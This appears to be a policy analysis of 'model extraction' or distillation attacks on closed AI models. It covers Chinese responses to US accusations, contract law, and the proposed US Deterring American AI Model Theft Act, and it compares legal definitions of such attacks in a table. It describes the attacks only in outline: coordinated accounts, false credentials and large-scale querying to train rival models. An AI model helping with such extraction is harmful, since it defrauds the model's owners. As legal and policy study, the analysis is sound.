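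The Chinese replies mostly contest the motives and consequences of the accusations. The Standard reported that Alibaba did not immediately respond when journalists asked about the June letter. A commentary from Fudan University argues that the American campaign against distillation reveals a deeper unease about China's advances, especially its open models. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported that China warned in September of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. The accused companies are best placed to help settle the question, because they hold the training records and could run the missing comparison.

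### Would a failed extraction still count?

The existing rules are mainly contractual. Toner explains that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all treated the campaigns as breaches of their terms of service, because the goal was to train competing models. She adds that distillation can't steal a model wholesale, though it might count as improper acquisition of trade secrets if it let a company recreate a competitor's training data. According to Interconnects, American academics and developers of open models worried about terms against competing use before the present dispute, but no company has taken action against the smaller ones. Export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Fortune*.

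Whether a customer breaks a contract of this kind depends on the customer's purpose. A customer who trains a competing model on a service's answers breaks it even if the new model is worse than the service's.

The main proposed law is the U.S. House's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. It would have the government identify foreign companies that carry out extraction attacks and, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, create a public list of them and authorise sanctions. A House committee approved an amended version 43 to 0 in April, and The Lobby's bill tracker, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), lists the full House vote as pending. On November 15, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) still urged the government to pass it.

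The original text defines a model extraction attack as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities "to replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The attacker must also get around access controls, use false or unauthorised credentials, or break terms that specifically forbid such training. Other definitions combine access, purpose and scale differently:

| Definition | Access | Purpose | Scale |
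|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September | Covert and unauthorised | To extract capabilities and replicate them in another model | "Industrial-scale" |
| CNAS | Unauthorised | To develop AI for a foreign adversary or companies under its jurisdiction | "At scale" |
| U.S. House of Representatives, original bill | Evades controls, uses false credentials or breaks specific terms | To replicate, develop, train or improve another model | No minimum |
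| Maldonado, proposed amendment | Intentional account fraud | To extract capabilities | "Systematic" |

Maldonado (2026) proposes the amendment in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*. She objects that terms of service are private contracts, which differ between companies, change often and can forbid harmless conduct. Suppose a foreign start-up opens an account under its real name, pays its bills and trains a small competing model on 10,000 answers, although the terms forbid it. This would count as an attack under the original bill but not under Maldonado's version, because the start-up committed no fraud.

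None of the four definitions requires that the extracting model improve. If the start-up's model didn't improve, its lawyers could argue that it had extracted no capability, but the bill gives that argument little support. The bill lets the government infer purpose from evidence that exists before anyone knows whether the training worked: the volume and pattern of queries, their concentration on particular capabilities, the use of coordinated accounts and the timing of another model's development.

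The bill is less clear about blocked attempts. Its definition of an "entity of concern" includes foreign companies that only attempt an attack, and the government would have to estimate the number of attempts. But the government's main task would be to identify companies that "have conducted or are currently conducting" attacks, which may leave out a company whose requests all failed.

A law can be reasonable without depending on gain, since deception and breach of contract can cause harm even when the stolen material is useless. Anthropic's own dispute with authors is comparable. They accused it of downloading books in bulk from pirate libraries to train its models, and it settled in 2025 for $1.5 billion, which Fortune (2026) reports was about $3,000 per book for roughly 500,000 works. The payment depended on the number of books, not on how much each had improved Claude.

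The result of an attack does matter in another part of the bill, where the U.S. House of Representatives text calls for an assessment of the economic and security consequences of "successful" attacks over the previous two years. The text doesn't define "successful". If it means only that a company obtained answers, the query logs would be enough to identify such attacks. If it means that the answers produced a better model, the government would need to estimate how good the model would have been without them.
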